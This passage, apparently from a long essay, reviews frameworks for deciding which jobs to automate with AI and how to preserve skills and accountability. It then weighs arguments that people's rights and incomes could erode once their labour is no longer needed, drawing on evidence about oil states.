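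Nobody has measured whether two analysts would fill in the form the same way. If they differ by one step on how much expert judgement a role needs, how well documented it is and how serious an error would be, their TKE scores can differ by about 0.12 under the paper's formulas. The design-approval role failed its gate by only 0.10, so a slightly more optimistic analyst could pass it.

One input seems to have the wrong effect. If a role currently detects new kinds of threat, its resilience score falls by about 0.17, which makes the role look safer to automate. A bank would presumably be more reluctant to remove the person who notices a new kind of fraud.

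### Customers' rights as a risk to the bank

The calculation counts customers' rights only insofar as violating them could cause trouble for the bank. In an example from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, a loan-approval role in the United Kingdom scores 0.85 on regulatory exposure and so becomes hybrid. If the law stopped requiring human review and nothing else changed, the score would fall to 0.68 by their formulas and the role would pass the gate. A wrongly refused applicant would need reasons and a correction just as much as before, but the bank would risk less by failing to provide them.

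The same formulas may give too little weight even to a binding law. The regulatory score depends partly on whether a decision affects customers or involves credit, and dismissing an employee does neither. Software that dismissed the bank's own staff could not score above 0.64, even in a country that required a human to make the decision. If the software also passed the other gates, the bank would break the law by following the result. A legal duty should rule out an outcome regardless of the average of the other scores.

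The order of the gates causes a further problem, because repealing a legal requirement for human review can give the human a bigger part in the work. Suppose the loan officer meets applicants in person and scores 0.90 on social capital, as the paper's branch adviser does. While the law requires human review, the role fails gate 4 and becomes hybrid, so AI does the work and she supervises. If the law is repealed, the role passes gate 4, fails gate 5 and becomes augment, so she makes the decision. The bank could fix this by checking every gate and applying the most protective result.

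Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that many decisions to automate, each safe on its own, can together leave nobody able to run a process by hand. They call this "automation debt" and measure it by the share of a process's working time that the bank has fully automated. Reaching 80% triggers a warning, unless the law requires a human to take part in at least one of the tasks.

The example is a loan process with five equally long tasks. If the bank automates all five, the warning appears. If the law requires a person to supervise underwriting, the task of deciding whether the loan is too risky, the automated share falls to 80%, which cancels the warning. Even one minute of required supervision in a hundred-minute process would cancel it, although such reviewers can easily end up approving whatever they see. Keeping a skilled underwriter by choice would not cancel it. Hybrid tasks also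 count as not automated, so if AI did all five tasks under supervision, the automated share would be zero.

The protocol also allows for change over time, though the software does not yet. It assumes that the risk to tacit knowledge grows by 0.03 a year. A role that scores 0.56 today would reach 0.71 in five years, and the advice would change from "automate" to "preserve". By then the bank might have no one left who knew how to do the work. The protocol also assumes that regulatory exposure grows by 0.05 a year as laws converge on mandatory oversight, but Britain has recently loosened its rules on automated decisions.

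The form has no field for whether a customer can refuse the automated version or for who gets the savings. It records how many employees have the role, but only as part of the risk to the bank's social capital. However many people lose their jobs, that number can change the composite score by at most 0.025.

These faults are easy to find because Rodríguez Arias and colleagues published every formula. A bank that only promised to consider the human side of automation would be much harder to check. The researchers also warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cuts it had already decided on, and they want a named person to approve every change.

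### Six conditions for genuine augmentation

The white paper by Wu and colleagues came out of CIVIC-AI, a 2026 workshop for researchers, companies and regulators. They judge the whole *workflow* (the sequence of tasks that people and AI share) when an organisation introduces AI and over the following years, rather than scoring a role before automation. They count the result as genuine augmentation only if it meets six conditions.

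| Condition | What happens without it |
| --- | --- |
| Durable net value | The apparent gain is work moved elsewhere, such as checking and repairs |
| Meaningful human control | People approve results that they cannot judge |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Nobody is responsible for an error, and a breakdown stops the work |
| Deepening learning | Workers miss chances to learn and come to depend on AI |
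| Career pathways | Junior jobs disappear and nobody can move up |
| Job purpose | AI does the work people like and leaves them the rest |

An organisation can assess the first three conditions when it introduces a system. The last three take years to assess, and a workflow that looks good at the start can fail them later.

By this definition, AI augments a person's work only if the person is learning and can override the machine, and someone answers for errors. Wu and colleagues' definition therefore already includes two of the five things that the preservation approach tries to protect, skill and accountability, so someone who favours preservation could accept most of the list.

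The conditions largely omit the other three things. Net value is totalled across everyone affected, so a workflow could meet that condition even if its owners took the whole gain. No condition gives a customer the right to an explanation or a way to refuse. The two approaches still disagree about jobs. A company that automated a whole occupation and ran an excellent appeals service might satisfy a supporter of preservation, but it would fail on career pathways.

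To decide how much to delegate, Wu and colleagues look at three properties of a task:

- *Verifiability*: can a qualified person inspect the result and see that it is wrong?
- *Reversibility*: can someone correct an error before it does serious harm?
- *Stakes*: what happens if the decision is wrong, late or hard to contest?

These tests work well for the benefit office. A report that nothing in a household has changed is usually easy to check and correct, so software can process it. An accusation of fraud can do serious harm before anyone corrects it, so a person should keep more authority over it. But how easily a reviewer can check a decision also depends on which records the reviewer sees, as Michigan's false accusations showed.

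The workshop's example is a social survey. Researchers decide the survey's purpose, write the main questions and interpret the answers. An AI interviewer rewords questions, asks follow-ups and makes a first attempt at *coding*, which means sorting the answers into categories. Wu and colleagues also want researchers to do initial coding themselves, even though coding seems ideal for AI because it is easy to check and redo. They give two reasons: people who see the AI's version first tend to be swayed by it, and junior researchers learn judgement by coding. The AI can still do its first attempt if researchers code a sample before they look at the AI's work.

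The six conditions require evidence that hardly anyone collects. In Singapore, 28.5% of firms said they had adopted AI, and 70.7% of those reported higher productivity. Wu and colleagues argue that these figures don't prove even the first condition is met, because they leave out much of the time employees spend checking and repairing the AI's work. They propose that organisations record, for each workflow, who may override the AI, what went wrong, how much total effort the work took and what the workers learned.

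### Practices that exercise a capacity

Both tests depend partly on AI making mistakes. If it made none, a bank would need less resilience and reviewers would have little to correct. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) therefore imagines an AI that does any specified task perfectly but has no authority to choose the goal, and asks what people would still need to learn.

Yao names five capacities: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising a system, and taking part in shared practices. An organisation should keep or redesign a practice that gives people a real opportunity to exercise a capacity that matters. Otherwise, AI should relieve people of it. A benefit agency with flawless software would still need people who could explain why the eligibility rule was worded as it was and hear an argument for changing it, but it would not need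 anyone to copy figures from payslips.

The test becomes urgent when a practice has serious consequences, when others treat its output as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and when the people affected need reasons or a way to refuse. The tax reports that AccComp's accountants signed but could not judge would probably qualify. The test does not apply to every small convenience, and autocomplete in a casual message would be exempt.

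For cases that qualify, Yao suggests a short "capacity impact statement". Suppose a university sets an essay to teach students to evaluate sources, and AI can now write it. The university would record what the essay used to teach, who relies on that ability and how students will still practise it, perhaps by defending their choice of sources aloud. It would also name in advance a sign that this arrangement was failing, such as students repeatedly being unable to defend their choices.

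This criterion covers contesting and refusing decisions, which the other two tests neglect, and it does not weaken as AI improves. Its main problem is the phrase "a capacity that matters". A bank manager and a rejected applicant may disagree about whether it matters that somebody can explain a refusal, and the criterion does not settle whose view counts. Yao does require the institution that removes a practice to justify doing so, which should at least prevent the removal from going unnoticed.

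### What people want to hand over

One could also ask the workers. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. For 844 tasks that they did on a computer, the workers rated how much they would want AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, even though the survey first prompted workers to think about losing their jobs and about how much they enjoyed the task. Strong feelings were rare, with 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. Workers who were at least moderately in favour most often wanted to free time for more valuable work, a reason given in 69% of responses. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above the midpoint.

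Shao and colleagues also report that an equal partnership between worker and AI was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. But they asked workers how much collaboration a task would *need*, so the answers partly reflect what workers thought AI could do in early 2025. Many might now say the same task needs less collaboration, even if they still want to be just as involved.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers about what 171 tasks meant to them, then used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The tasks AI was most likely to affect were the ones workers associated more with happiness, freedom and creativity. Tasks that depended on relationships and personal contact were less exposed. The creativity result did not hold when the researchers used only the human ratings, so it is less certain. Still,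 the findings give little support to the hope that AI will mainly take over the boring parts of work.

People are more willing to give up work that feels pointless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used 620 ratings, apparently from the same 202 workers, to score tasks on whether they felt unnecessary, embarrassing or done only for appearances. When a task's score was one standard deviation higher, the wish to automate it tended to be 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement.

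Tasks that scored high for pointlessness included processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. A loan applicant may not consider the processing pointless, and Santander's protocol requires human supervision for a similar task. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that work that feels meaningless may serve compliance or accountability, and suggest that reliable AI could preserve that function. That may be true of filling in a form correctly, but a correct form does not make anyone accountable for a wrong decision.

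Outside work, how much people want to delegate to AI depends heavily on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2026, of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine situations, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health. People who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it.

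Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while they stay involved or keep the final say. Their coding of the written answers supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. About 66% of the answers asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked AI to carry out the task, but only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, override or decide. Perhaps people took that right for granted. If they did not, a designer who followed their stated wishes would leave it out.

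### Who should apply the tests

All three tests leave much of the decision to the organisation that wants to automate, which knows the work best but also keeps the savings. At Santander's lab, a regulator could see from the record of signed changes that someone had altered a weight, but not that an analyst had understated how much judgement a job requires.

Workers are better placed to rate that judgement because they deal with the exceptions. Management and workers could each fill in the form, and an outsider could look at the roles where their answers differed. Developers are a poor substitute for workers. In the survey by Ranjit and colleagues, developers tended to favour AI that was polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical. Start-ups do not seem to follow workers' wishes closely. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed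 by the investor Y Combinator with the tasks in their survey, and 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

But workers should not make the final decision on tasks that protect other people. A loan officer may be glad to stop writing explanations that applicants need. Applicants should judge whether an explanation is good enough, and a bank could test this by asking a few of them why it refused the loan and what they could do about it. Legislators should decide which rights no score can outweigh. None of these tests covers how to divide the savings, so that needs a separate negotiation.

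Doing this for every piece of software would be far too much trouble. Yao wants the depth of review to depend on the stakes and on how easily someone can reverse the change. A drafting aid may need only a sentence of justification, but software used to accuse people of fraud should need approval from someone outside the agency.

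## Whether rights and incomes last once labour is not needed

An official outside the agency can stop a bad fraud system only if the government keeps her in office and obeys her. Governments accept such limits partly because they depend on the people those limits protect to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI ended that dependence, a government could repeal the protections, ignore them or stop paying for them. This objection is more serious for the preservation approach than a flaw in any particular appeal or fund, because it applies to all of them.

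### Three versions of the argument

The objection is about *leverage*, the ability to make others worse off by refusing to cooperate, as dockworkers can by striking. Three works argue that most people's rights and incomes depend on something similar, though their arguments require different premises.

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that people who control something essential to production can demand both pay and a voice in decisions. For most workers, that thing is knowledge. Employers cannot take it from them, and no one person knows enough to run a company, so power has to be spread among many people. But once a machine holds the knowledge, the machine's owner can copy it, sell it and accumulate more. Workers whom machines can replace then lose bargaining power, first over wages and later in politics. The output of a fully automated economy could still be shared widely, but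 the recipients could do little to stop a later change that left them with nothing.

This version assumes that machines replace most workers rather than making them more valuable, that few people own the machines, and that economic power turns into political power. Brynjolfsson illustrates the third assumption with free trade. Economists proposed opening markets and compensating the people who lost as a result, but the winners gained power and did not compensate them. The losers still had some power because they could vote, and their backlash led to tariffs, which are a poor substitute for compensation.

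*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from work to government and culture. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need people to run. A state needs its citizens' taxes. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse orders, and officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law. If AI provides the revenue and does this work, the state has less need to respond to what people want. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or ministry replaces people for its own reasons, and those that hold back fall behind.

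The premises here are that AI becomes a better or cheaper choice than people in nearly every role, including policing and war, that those who keep people anyway lose out to competitors, and that institutions have stayed tolerable largely because they need people. The last premise is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society whose institutions don't need people.

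They also argue that redistribution could make matters worse. If the state pays everyone's income out of taxes on AI, citizens lose the influence they had over the government as taxpayers, and the government gains power over them. Funds that share the gains of automation, like the dockworkers', would have this problem if a whole country lived on them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. Schools, courts and roads pay for themselves when citizens are productive, but a government that gets its revenue from AI has no financial reason to provide them once citizens stop being productive. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

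This leads to neglect only if governments, in the long run, serve whoever provides their revenue, and the second reason is too weak to prevent this. Drago and Laine do not regard that as certain, but they cite cases in which technology changed who held power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, but iron could arm armies of ordinary men, and power spread out again.

### What oil has done to governments

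Oil states are the best available test of whether rights and incomes last once labour is not needed, because their governments can fund themselves by selling oil and need little from most of their citizens. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states*.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Until 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. Afterwards, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the difference to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over their oil industries and began to collect money that had gone to foreign companies.

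Haber and Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil, such as their history, so they followed individual countries from 1800 to 2006 to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such tendency.

Andersen and Ross replied that the long period hides the effect. If oil began to protect autocrats only when governments took control of the revenue, nearly two centuries of earlier data would dilute the result. When they allowed for a change after 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's own models, they found that oil hindered democracy. Ross adds that high oil income sustained for years may help a dictator in a way that a sudden rise does not. Ross is a party to this dispute, but another team confirmed the change around 1980, and a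 pooled analysis of 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

Declining oil production also seems to make countries more democratic. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose production had peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic, though this is weak evidence because much of the world was becoming more democratic in those decades. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

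There is some direct evidence that taxes are part of the reason. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which a "taxation" treatment led them to monitor their officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not.

For established democracies, the evidence is much weaker. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and damages poor ones with weak institutions. Norway fits the last pattern. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. It now gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and, according to Drago and Laine, has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund.

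Even autocrats differ in how well they provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. A ruler with good enough surveillance and armed drones might have no such fear, and so might not provide for people whose labour is no longer needed.

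### How far AI resembles oil

The comparison helps the objection in some respects and weakens it in others.

| Feature | Oil state | State that lives on AI | Effect on the objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People the government still needs | Soldiers, police, officials, some oil workers | Possibly very few | Stronger |
| How long the income lasts | Until the oil runs out or the price collapses | No obvious limit | Stronger |
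| Who gets the money first | Mostly state companies since the 1970s | Mostly private companies | Depends on taxes and ownership |
| Customers | Largely abroad | Many at home, while they have money | Somewhat weaker |
| Government when the money arrives | Often already an autocracy | In some countries, an old democracy | Weaker for those countries |

At first, automation may reduce government revenue. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second pays no payroll tax and has no employees to pay income tax. So a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing work has a financial reason to protect jobs, or at least to tax the companies that eliminate them. Of these two policies, only taxing the companies would make the government more like an oil state.

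Anyone who wants to share the profits from AI faces a dilemma. If Ross is right about the 1970s, oil strengthened autocrats only once their governments collected the revenue. While private companies keep the profits from AI, a government still needs its other taxpayers, but people without work get nothing. If the government taxes those profits heavily and pays everyone an income, people without work have enough to live on, but the government has the kind of revenue that made oil rulers independent of taxpayers.

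A country could reduce this danger by giving citizens the shares themselves and taxing their dividends. The government would then have to ask voters for its money, and the Indonesian experiment gives some reason to think that voters would watch how it was spent. But the government could still avoid asking voters by taxing the companies directly. Many countries have no large AI companies, so they would first have to find revenue to share.

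### People who already live without working

Many people have rights although nobody needs their work, which is an obvious objection to the idea that rights last only as long as people are useful. Pensioners, children and people too ill to work either vote or have relatives who vote, and rich democracies spend a great deal on them.

But most of them have a connection to someone's work. Children will grow up to work. Pensioners used to work, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. People who have never been able to work are a better example, and their treatment shows that decency and fellow feeling have some influence. Still, they are a minority in a society where the majority has leverage and may want the same protection for itself or its children. Nobody knows how a government would treat a whole population it did not need.

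Pensioners are a more useful example for separating the two reasons Drago and Laine give. They have little labour to withhold, but they do well in many democracies because they vote. So people could lose their leverage at work without losing everything, as long as elections still decided who governs.

Generosity might also become cheaper. Suppose that wages now make up 60% of a country's output. If AI raised output tenfold, paying everyone their old wage would take only

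60% ÷ 10 = 6%

of the new total. A ruling group would gain much less, relative to its wealth, by cutting people off than it would today. Kulveit and colleagues point to a limit on this argument: machines may compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. A payment that keeps pace with old wages would then buy less food and housing, even if entertainment and medical advice became almost free. A fixed share of output would protect people better than a fixed sum, because it would grow with the economy, though rising prices for scarce goods could still reduce what it bought.

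### Securing rights beforehand

People could use their current leverage to secure lasting rights by writing protections into constitutions, strengthening courts and elections, and spreading the ownership of AI widely. Norway's experience supports doing this early, since its institutions were in place before its oil revenue arrived.

Alaska shows that a constitution can protect a public fund without protecting the income people receive from it. In 1976 the state's voters amended its constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, but the constitution protects only the fund's capital. In 2016, when low oil prices had left a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The voters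 who lost half their dividend had jobs and could remove the governor, but that leverage did not prevent the cut. Still, the state has kept paying some dividend for more than four decades.

Income from broadly owned shares is harder to take away than a state dividend, because a government would have to confiscate shares from millions of people. But owners need courts to enforce their rights, and if most people sold their shares when they needed cash, ownership would become concentrated again. A rule against selling would prevent that, but people could not then sell their shares in an emergency.

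The main counter-argument is that written guarantees still have to be enforced. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but give voters less influence, because politicians would rely on AI to write laws that voters could not understand, and police with AI could stop protests before they grew. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. Drago and Laine are more hopeful. They want to strengthen democratic institutions, build defences against AI catastrophes so that governments have less excuse to centralise power, and give individual users control of AI.

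Both groups worry that competition between states would erode any rights and incomes a country had secured for its people. That worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on the cost. If supporting the whole population took 6% of output, a country could probably afford it and still defend itself. If it took half, a rival that spent nothing on its people would have a large advantage.

### Whether staying in the task gives people leverage

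Keeping people in their tasks, as a supporter of the augmentation approach might recommend, protects their rights and incomes only if they are really needed. If a machine does the work better and a person stays only because a rule requires it, her employer would lose nothing if she left. Her wage then depends on the rule, and a government can repeal a rule about staffing as easily as one about appeals. Tools that make people's expertise more valuable, as in the pro-worker proposal, avoid this problem as long as they keep people necessary.

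The rule can itself give workers some leverage. If American dockworkers struck, for example, their employers could not run the new yard cranes without breaking the contract's rule on operators. Such rules also keep people organised and earning while a society negotiates something more lasting. But this leverage depends on the contract, which a government that wanted the port open could set aside. With older cranes, the government would still have had to find people who could drive them.

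Work that involves force or punishment is different because refusing to do it can protect other people, as when a soldier refuses to fire on a crowd or a judge refuses to jail an opponent of the government. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why states depend on people, a society should keep people in these tasks even after machines can do them better. It would have to recruit them widely, protect them when they refuse, and forbid the government to use a machine instead. So the objection gives some support to the augmentation approach's strictest rule, but mainly for armies, police forces and courts.

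### How much work might remain

All three versions of the argument assume that AI leaves little for people to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people were still essential for a fifth of all tasks, those people could have considerable leverage. The feared outcome would then be less likely, but this does not show how to prevent it if progress continues.

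The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work might remain if machines could do every useful task more productively than people. He describes three limits to automation and questions how long each would last.

The first is *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 home visits, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The machine is better at both. But a machine gives up ten reports for every visit it makes, and a person gives up only one, so it is efficient for people to make the visits. That secures her a task but not a living. Nobody will pay her more than it would cost to send the machine:

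highest hourly wage = (her output ÷ the machine's output) × the machine's hourly cost

If a machine can do an hour of a worker's labour in six minutes, she can earn at most a tenth of what the machine costs per hour. That limit would be $2 an hour if the machine cost $20 an hour, and $50 if machines were so scarce that they cost $500. Her income would therefore depend on the price of robots and computing power, which she does not control, and she would have little leverage because her employer could use the machine instead.

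Susskind's second limit is *preference*. People may want a human to do something even when a machine does it better, because they admire the skill, find it beautiful that a person made the thing, or want someone who can feel for them. Chess computers have beaten the best players for decades, but human chess is as popular as ever. However, tastes can change, and customers need money. For example, Drago and Laine argue that parents may want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers has little reason to fund the schools. If people already had an income from shares or a public fund, they might spend much of it on one another's teaching, care and music. This work could give them a purpose and circulate the money, but it could not replace the original income.

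The third limit is *moral judgement*. Many people believe a human ought to decide whether to sentence a prisoner or fire a weapon. Susskind thinks this limit would last only if people kept that belief no matter how much better the machine's results became. If they care about results at all, they might eventually give it up once a machine is good enough. The case for human soldiers and judges is stronger if it rests on their ability to refuse, because a more accurate machine does not weaken that reason.

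### What labour data from late 2026 can show

Employment and wage figures can show whether firms want fewer workers, and which ones. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first and dismiss experienced staff later. A fall in junior hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI would fit their account, but a weak economy or high interest rates could also cause it. Nor would it show whether experienced staff will be dismissed later.

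Labour figures from 2026 cannot show whether rights survive once human labour is not needed, because states and firms still need a great deal of it. Even high wages would not show that workers' incomes will last. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, presumably because output grows while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete.

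Public accounts may be a better guide than unemployment to what governments have reason to do. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether revenue shifts from taxes on people's income to taxes on AI companies, so that the accounts look more like those of Norway or of Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. That shift could happen while unemployment was still low.
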